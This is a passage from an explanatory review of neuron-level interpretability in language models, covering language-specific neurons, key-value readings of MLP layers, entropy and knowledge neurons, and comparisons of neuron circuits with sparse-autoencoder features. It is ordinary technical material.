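*Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) describes the intervention more precisely. It sets the top k experts to the values they typically have when the concept is present, whatever the input. In the notation of the translation study this is β = −1, so the neuron reaches the target mean but doesn't overshoot it. The method relies on the relation

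p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) p(x)

where x is a text and c is the concept. The language model already provides p(x), the probability of the text, and the hypothesis is that the expert units provide p(c | x), the probability that the text contains the concept. Each unit gets its rank separately, however. As Sajjad and colleagues note, rankings of this kind don't find groups of neurons that represent a concept only in combination.

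### Language-specific neurons and LAPE

The language of a text is an especially convenient property to control, because a program can reliably check whether the output is in French. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. For each neuron, they measured pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. They divided these shares by their sum to get p′ₖ and calculated the entropy

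LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. These are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | English | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.0072 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
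| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

For neuron A, the four shares sum to 0.80, so p′ is 0.90, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.43 with natural logarithms. Neuron B gets the same score although it is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and required a minimum activation probability in at least one language. In the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, this minimum was 0.515, which A reaches but B does not.

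Neuron C shows two weaknesses of the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can count one neuron as specific to more than one language, as it can with C for French and Spanish. And if the researcher leaves Spanish out of the comparison, C's score falls to zero and C appears specific to French alone.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model. Many were shared between languages, since the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. English had 836, and each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000. Most of the neurons were in the first few and last few layers, including about 7,000 in the second layer. Later studies have kept the score but changed the cut-off. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented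 Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the lowest-scoring 5%, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries 1% to 5%, so the number of "language-specific" neurons depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

### Switching languages off and on

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
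|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language were worst when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as removing the French ones. The neurons seem to be as specific to a group of related languages as to a single language.

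Without its Simplified Chinese neurons, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. In this example, the model lost the Simplified script more than the Chinese language, which fits the claim in the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). That paper also uses LAPE to find language-associated units.

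Tang and colleagues also raised the neurons' activations to their average for a language. Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Raising the activations increased the share of answers in the question's language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French. The average quality rating over six languages rose only from 3.79 to 3.95, and the rating for Vietnamese fell, though Tang and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as remarkable.

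Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted the expert-unit method to languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over a text and ranked neurons by how well this average identified the language. They then fixed the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons at their median values for that language. The bottom neurons are useful because an unusually low activation can also identify a language. Like the expert-unit study, they counted other units as well as MLP neurons, for a total of about 1.36 million in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with the 352,000 counted by Tang and colleagues.

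They let each model write 100 texts without a prompt and checked the language. These are averages over six target languages:

| Model | In the target language before | After |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM (564 million parameters) | 9.3% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 14.5% | 35.7% |

The method worked far better in the two models with deliberately multilingual training data. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, and its French output rose only from 2% to 7%. The 2,000 neurons are also only about 0.15% of Llama 2's neurons, compared with 0.9% of XGLM's.

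Kojima and colleagues report that any two languages shared less than 5% of their neurons. This seems to conflict with the overlap in the LAPE study, but Kojima and colleagues' method makes overlap unlikely. Spanish texts count as negative examples in the search for French neurons, so a neuron that responds to both languages scores poorly for each.

They also prompted Llama 2 to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu without naming the target language. Normally the model repeated the English. With the French neurons fixed, it translated the sentence into French. The model could already translate, and the neurons determined the target language. The same method worked for the other languages, although the Chinese version lost the name Machu Picchu.

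### Whether language neurons help with other tasks

If these neurons carried a model's knowledge of a language, activating them might improve its performance in languages it handles badly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while setting the target language's neurons to various values.

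One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Setting the LAPE neurons raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at best and lowered it by 9.2 at worst. The other was to answer questions about a passage. These are the percentages of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Model and language | Unchanged | Set to the mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
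| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 14 |

Training the attention layers and only the language neurons in the MLP layers didn't help either, and training random neurons instead gave similar results. This is a weaker test, because training the attention layers may have left little for the neurons to improve.

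Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them also destroys information that the task needs. They also argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, because setting neurons to zero did little harm to task performance. But that isn't true of their question answering results, where zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered the score in all six cases. Zeroing did little harm when the answer was only a label, or when they selected neurons by a different method. A simpler explanation is that these neurons matter most when the model has to write in the language. In Mistral Nemo, setting the Chinese neurons to their mean seems to have changed the form of the answers more than their content. It halved the exact matches but lowered the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, only from 74.9 to 74.0.

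Neither task was translation, and the Machu Picchu example comes from a model released in 2023. It is therefore still unclear whether language neurons improve translation by current models.

LAPE works less well for programming languages. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, removed the neurons that LAPE selected in Llama-3.1-8B for each of five languages. Removing the JavaScript neurons raised the share of JavaScript problems the model solved from 41% to 47%. Removing the Python neurons lowered its Python score from 46% to 43% and its JavaScript score from 41% to 26%. The small differences may be due to chance, but the large drop in JavaScript is hard to explain if the neurons are specific to Python. Yin and colleagues instead rank neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the prediction depends on each neuron.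 They report that removing these neurons mostly affected the intended language.

### A handle without a representation

Setting a neuron can change a property of the output even if the neuron carries no information about that property. Suppose a decoder writes a verb in the present tense whenever

0.1x₁ + x₂ > 0

where x₂ is 1 for present-tense verbs and −1 for past-tense ones, and x₁ has nothing to do with tense. Both normally stay between −1 and 1, so x₁ can change the sum by at most 0.1 and x₂ always decides the tense. But setting x₁ to 20 adds 2 to the sum and puts every verb in the present. The neuron x₁ is a reliable handle on tense, though tense is represented entirely in x₂.

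Bau and colleagues chose neurons that predict the property, so theirs is a better case than this one. But a change that requires a value of −20 or −50 doesn't show that the decoder relies on the neuron at its normal values. The Russian and Spanish present tenses and the singular "La parte interesada" are stronger evidence, because the values that produced them are within the neuron's possible range. Setting other neurons to the same values would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one.

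A neuron that the model normally uses to control its output may hold only a small part of the relevant information. Fixing the French neurons selects French, but the rest of the network has to supply the words and grammar. Similarly, the sentiment neuron controls the tone of a generated review, but a sentiment classifier can work without it.

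## What neurons do to later layers and to the prediction

An MLP neuron's output weights, its column of W_out, determine what it adds to the residual stream. Most neuron studies before 2020 examined only what makes a neuron activate. Circuits researchers also study what it adds, and they can often work this out from the weights without running the model.

### Keys and values

The approach owes much to language researchers in Tel Aviv and Seattle. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward layer, without its bias terms, as

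FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where f is the non-linear function, kᵢ (the key) is neuron i's input weights and vᵢ (the value) is its output weights. This is the usual computation, written out one neuron at a time.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most, and they found at least one pattern for every neuron. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to sentence beginnings that shared words, and neurons in upper layers to ones that shared a topic. Such patterns are weak evidence on their own of what a neuron does, since Bolukbasi and colleagues later got equally readable lists from random directions in BERT.

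Geva and colleagues also studied the neurons' values, a newer subject. They took each neuron's strongest example and checked whether the next word was the one the neuron's value favours most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, which is low but almost 9,000 times higher than chance. One neuron in layer 15 favours "part", and the next word was "part" in 92% of its 50 strongest examples, such as "owing in large part".

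A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual neuron.

### From output weights to words

A GPT-type model ends by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row u_w for each token w. The result is a score for every token, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we ignore the normalisation, a neuron with activation a changes the probability of token w according to

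p(w) ∝ exp(u_w · x) · exp(a u_w · w_out)

where x is the stream without the neuron's contribution. The product W_U w_out therefore lists the neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary, per unit of activation.

Suppose a model has a stream of three coordinates and a vocabulary of four tokens, with these unembedding rows:

- "1970": (3, 1, 0)
- "cat": (0, 2, 0)
- "ing": (0, −1, 0)
- "ed": (0, −2, 0)

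A neuron with output weights (1, 0, 0) adds 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 3 to the logit of "1970" and nothing to the others. If all four tokens were equally likely before, an activation of 1 raises the probability of "1970" from 25% to 87%. These are the effects of four possible neurons:

| Output weights | "1970" | "cat" | "ing" | "ed" | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 2.33 |
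| (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | −1.15 | 2.33 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.36 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The first neuron promotes one token, the second suppresses it, the third favours whole words over word endings, and the fourth seems to have no effect.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such lists are readable in real models. Annotators looked for patterns in the 30 tokens that each output vector promotes most. In GPT-2, 37% of these tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The output vectors' lists were therefore more readable than the random ones, though many of their tokens fitted no pattern.

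They also found that when a word lost first place in a layer of GPT-2, it was mainly because other words overtook it, not because neurons lowered its score. The layer's ten strongest neurons gave the losing word an average score of 0.1, while words that rose to first place and stayed there got an average of 1.3. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word.

Output weights can also guide an intervention. The researchers picked ten neurons whose output weights promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

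### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers have one of three effects on the vocabulary:

- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
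- **Partition neurons** divide the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

The statistics in the table above distinguish prediction, suppression and partition neurons automatically. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they affect a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. The difference is much clearer with a real vocabulary. If a neuron raised 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equally and left the others alone, the kurtosis would be about 142, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance because they affect most tokens.

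Prediction neurons become steadily more common after the middle of GPT2-medium, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the final layers. All five training runs showed this pattern, and five Pythia models largely did too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revise the 2022 conclusion to say that late layers build predictions by suppressing words as well as promoting them.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think this seemingly self-defeating pattern occurs because the neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain. If earlier neurons have made a year 95% likely in contexts where a year follows only 80% of the time, lowering that probability improves the model's predictions on average. The activations fit this explanation, but they can't show that the suppression improves predictions.

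### Entropy neurons

Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its output weights affect the logits more uniformly than any other neuron's. Weight decay should have shrunk the weights of a useless neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues suggested that this one acts through the final LayerNorm.

The argument is simplest with RMSNorm. Split the final stream into x = r + cn, where n is a direction of length 1 that W_U maps to zero, and r is the rest, at right angles to n. With d coordinates and a root mean square of s, the logit of token w is

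z_w = (u_w · r) / s, where s = √((‖r‖² + c²) / d)

A neuron that writes along n changes c. This leaves u_w · r alone but increases s, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens v and w is

p(v) / p(w) = exp((u_v − u_w) · r / s)

which approaches 1 as s grows. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution becomes flatter, meaning that its entropy rises. LayerNorm's rescaling works in the same way.

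The fourth neuron in the example does this, because W_U ignores the third coordinate. Suppose the stream is (1, 1, 1) before the neuron writes to it and (1, 1, 5) afterwards. The root mean square rises from 1 to 3:

| Final stream | "1970" | "cat" | "ing" | "ed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 87.4% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| (1, 1, 5) | 54.4% | 27.9% | 10.3% | 7.4% |

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945 at increasingly large values, the entropy of the model's prediction rose sharply while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. But the researchers acknowledge that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model normally uses it this way, and in some cases a higher activation lowered entropy.

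Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these neurons at their natural activations. The team included Gurnee and also Belinkov, of the translation group, who had noticed similar neurons earlier with Katz and suggested that they add a constant bias. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the average change in loss, first normally (the total effect) and then with LayerNorm's scale frozen (the direct effect). The share of the effect that passes through the scale is

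1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's entropy neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream that barely affect W_U's output. Models from four other families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, have similar neurons.

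One of these neurons slightly increases GPT-2 small's loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In texts that repeat a passage of 100 tokens, the model becomes very confident during the second copy. Preventing this neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The activation fell when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, so those heads help activate the neuron.

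A second type of neuron, the token frequency neuron, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Pythia-410M on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, and one of its token frequency neurons moves the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens.

### Neurons that switch off an attention head

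A neuron in an earlier layer can also affect the prediction by changing what later layers do. An attention head's weights over the tokens add up to 1, so attention to the marker at the start of the text leaves less for the other tokens. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the vector the head copies from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. The output of a head that gives the marker 95% of its attention is therefore roughly a tenth of its usual size.

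To find neurons that control this, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

score = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_start

where W_Q is the matrix that a head uses to decide what to look for, and k_start is the vector that the head matches against for the marker. A positive score means that the neuron increases attention to the marker. They tested a high-scoring neuron in layer 4 by deleting its contribution from the input of a single head in layer 5. The head then paid less attention to the marker and produced a larger output. The deletion changed nothing else that the head received, so this is direct evidence that the neuron suppresses that head.

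### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the key-value view to look for facts in BERT. The model had to fill the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each MLP neuron by

Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has activation a, and P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Its exact value is P(ā) − P(0), the amount by which the probability falls when someone sets that neuron alone to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

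Some high-scoring neurons might support a particular wording rather than the fact, so Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored well on most of the differently worded prompts for a fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five, so we can learn little from it about how BERT stores facts. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

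Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. This drop is partly due to how the neurons were chosen. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%, while doubling those of neurons chosen for high activation slightly lowered it.

They then tried to replace facts by editing the output weights of about four neurons:

v ← v − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. This changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. In another test, they set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero to erase a whole relation. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 107% on the erased relation and by 1% on others. Erasing work locations was less precise, with increases of 141% and 10%.

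In 2024, Niu and colleagues argued that knowledge neurons capture word patterns more than facts. The editing results are compatible with this criticism, because the edit adds the new word directly to the neuron's output. It can therefore succeed whenever the neuron is active on the prompt, even if nothing else the model produces about Ireland changes.

The activations on other text are also ambiguous. On web sentences containing both parts of a fact, with the answer hidden, the neurons' average activation was 0.485, compared with 0.019 on sentences containing only the first part. But for Dublin, the sentences with the highest activation use the words "capital and largest city", while those with the lowest use "Ireland's famed city". A neuron that responds to the word "capital" near "Ireland" would behave the same way. A better test would change a country's capital in the model and then ask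 a differently worded question whose answer depends on that change. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences with one-word answers, and leave open whether the model can use the stored facts in reasoning.

### Neurons in newer models

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated MLP neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the most common version, the activation is

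Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a function much like GeLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can promote a set of words in one context and suppress it in another. This blurs the distinction between prediction and suppression neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 gated models by comparing the direction each one reads (w_in) with the direction it writes (w_out), mainly by their cosine. A neuron with a cosine above 0.5 tends to strengthen the direction it detects, which they call enrichment. One with a cosine below −0.5 weakens it, which they call depletion. In 3,000 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values beyond ±0.5 aren't accidental.

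In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and the share rose to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were enrichment neurons whose gate reads a different direction. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between a neuron's read and write directions was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers, so findings about neurons in older models may not apply to newer ones.

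Gerstner and Schütze's case studies come from the last layers of another model, OLMo-7B. They chose neurons that they expected to be readable. One neuron promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review". Another mostly weakens "again", possibly in favour of "meanwhile" or "instead". They suggest that enrichment neurons add related information about a concept and that depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction, but they left the ablation experiments for later work.

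A neuron can also write several unrelated things at once. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate them using only the weights. They look for a direction v that is close to a neuron's weights w but has an effect on the vocabulary with higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. They then exclude the tokens that this direction affects most and search again, up to 50 times per neuron.

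To test the results on input weights, the researchers had a language model describe each direction and write sentences that do or don't fit the description. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 71% of the directions, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In two layers of Gemma 2, the success rates were only 46% and 47%, so even a readable direction often fails to predict the neuron's behaviour. The method is also poorly suited to entropy neurons, because it looks for effects on particular words and these neurons have hardly any.

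### Why studies of hidden-state dimensions missed these roles

The translation and BERT researchers could not have found most of these roles with the neurons they studied. A hidden-state dimension in BERT is a position in the shared residual stream, and it has no column of output weights that describes what it writes. Changing it shows only the combined effect of everything that follows. The LSTM coordinates in the translation encoders do have outgoing weights, but these lead into the rest of the encoder and the decoder rather than directly to the vocabulary.

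An entropy neuron is especially hard to recognise in the residual stream's coordinates, because its role depends on how the unembedding matrix W_U acts on a combination of them. Training a probe to predict linguistic labels would not favour that combination.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 that accounts for whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb. The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, although both describe the same layers.

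## Neurons or learned features as the units of a circuit

A circuit is a set of units inside a model that together produce a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. From about 2023, much circuits research switched from MLP neurons to learned features as these units. In 2026, some researchers returned to neurons, partly because they found earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage.

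### Why researchers turned to learned dictionaries

A circuit is easier to understand if each of its units has one role. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron contributed to an answer would reveal little about how the model reached that answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) suggests that superposition causes such neurons and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for the underlying features.

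An SAE turns a vector of activations x into a longer list f of feature activations, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activations, so most of them are zero. Suppose x has two coordinates, the biases are zero, and both the encoder and the decoder use three directions at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). If x is (−2, 3.464), its dot products with these directions are −2, 4 and −2. ReLU turns them into f = (0, 4, 0), and 4 × (−0.5, 0.866) rebuilds x exactly. The list (1, 5, 1) would also rebuild x, because the three directions add up to zero, but its penalty would be 7λ instead of 4λ. The SAE therefore represents this two-coordinate vector with one active feature out of three.

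In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. The team concluded that features are better units of analysis than individual neurons. That conclusion depends on whether the features are easier to understand than the neurons. The number of features alone doesn't support it, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Even if the features are easier to understand, results from a one-layer model can't show whether they are also better units for tracing a computation through many layers.

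### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues point out a drawback of this approach. Neurons are part of the network, but finding directions that don't line up with them requires an extra module, such as an autoencoder, which only approximates the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much of the residual stream's variance a set of published SAEs failed to reconstruct in Gemma-2-2B. On their prompts, it ranged from 6% in the first layer they covered to 53% in a late one. Researchers usually add the missing part back as an error term so that the model behaves normally, but the circuit then contains a term that nobody can interpret.

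The features also depend on the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose a dictionary has a unit for plural nouns and another for the word "cars". The sparsity penalty is lower if the "cars" unit also carries the information that the word is plural, so the plural unit may stay off on "cars". This exception comes from the SAE's training and may not reflect how the language model represents plurals.

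Arora and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which supervised methods often outperformed SAEs. These results are a problem for some uses of SAEs, but they don't show that neurons are better. The more relevant objection is that circuit researchers had rarely tested neurons properly. For example, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a circuit-tracing method in 2025 that uses cross-layer transcoders, learned dictionaries that approximate what MLP layers compute. Their baseline selected neurons by activation instead of applying the gradient-based procedure used for the learned features.

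### What made neurons look worse

Arora and colleagues identified two other ways earlier studies had put neurons at a disadvantage. These studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of with the neurons that produce this output. They had also mostly estimated importance with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models.

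The team tested both on a benchmark by Marks and colleagues with four kinds of sentence. In one, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has". Each sentence has a counterfactual partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural, here "The secretary near the cars". For each kind, the team used 300 pairs to find a circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and another 40 to test it. Their metric m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

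Both methods score a unit v by multiplying two quantities:

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] × slope of m with respect to v

where x is the original sentence and x′ its partner. A unit scores highly if its activation differs between the sentences and m is sensitive to it. Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten points between the two activations. It is the same idea as the knowledge-neuron score, but starts from the partner's activation instead of zero.

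The alternative, relevance patching (RelP), calculates a single slope in a simplified version of the model. It runs the sentence normally, then treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's non-linear function as constants. A gated neuron still multiplies two inputs, so multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results counts the product twice. If the inputs are 2 and 3, this gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12 instead of 6. RelP therefore halves the slopes. The final test uses the original model, so these simplifications affect only which neurons the researchers select.

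To test a circuit, they kept the selected units and replaced the others with their mean activations. They calculated

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

where m(none) is the result when every unit has its mean activation. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units replaced and the others kept. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6, and it falls to 1 when all the units have their means. If the circuit alone gives 5.5, faithfulness is 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives 1.25, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0.

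With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. RelP closed this gap. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and according to the paper's abstract, about 100 are enough to control the model's behaviour. Most of the earlier disadvantage therefore came from the choice of coordinates, and the rest came from the attribution method.

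A neuron counts separately for each position in the sentence, so the circuit may contain fewer distinct neurons than this small number. The comparison covers only MLP neurons, not the attention heads, which move information from the subject to the end of the sentence. If the mean activations come from similar sentences, they also preserve what those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The neurons were still the sparsest units under zero ablation, which the researchers report for circuits found without counterfactual partners.

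A small circuit can also contain neurons that are hard to describe. The team examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. Neurons in the middle layers mostly responded to the subject's number, and neurons in the last layers to the form of the upcoming verb. But one important neuron is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese words for "can". These neurons help the model choose the right verb, but most do not respond only to grammatical number in English.

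Li and Subramani's results from Gemma-2-2B seem to contradict the finding that neuron circuits are as small as SAE circuits. Their neuron circuits had 2,242 units on average and their SAE circuits had 226, yet removing either did similar damage. Much of the difference in size comes from how they selected the units. For each example, they started with the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. For SAEs, they started with 10% of only those features whose activation differed between an example and its counterfactual, or about 1,100 to 3,100. Their results show that a few hundred features can matter as much as a few thousand neurons, but they don't show that so many neurons are necessary.

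### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders and found separate groups of features for steps such as identifying Texas and preparing to name a capital. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

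For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. Using the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the researchers picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

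Arora and colleagues call it striking that the six groups match those in the transcoder study. However, they knew these categories when they picked the 23 neurons, and the diagram omits the other 234. The interventions are better evidence because they tested whether the labels could predict changes in the answer, although the researchers chose the multiplier for each group.

The clearest result comes from a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by varying this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This is a much smaller intervention than the values of −20 and −50 in the translation experiments, so it is better evidence that the model normally uses the neuron for this step.

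In another experiment, the team tested 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 to look for neurons that track the last digit of a sum. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose importance to the answer reliably distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums. Ameisen and colleagues had found similar features with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At least for these tasks, researchers can find comparable steps in the neurons without training a dictionary.

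Neuron circuits are still hard to read. A thousand neurons can have up to about 500,000 connections between them, and the researchers needed around 100,000 connections to reach more than 80% faithfulness on the agreement benchmark. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether a task uses the same neurons each time

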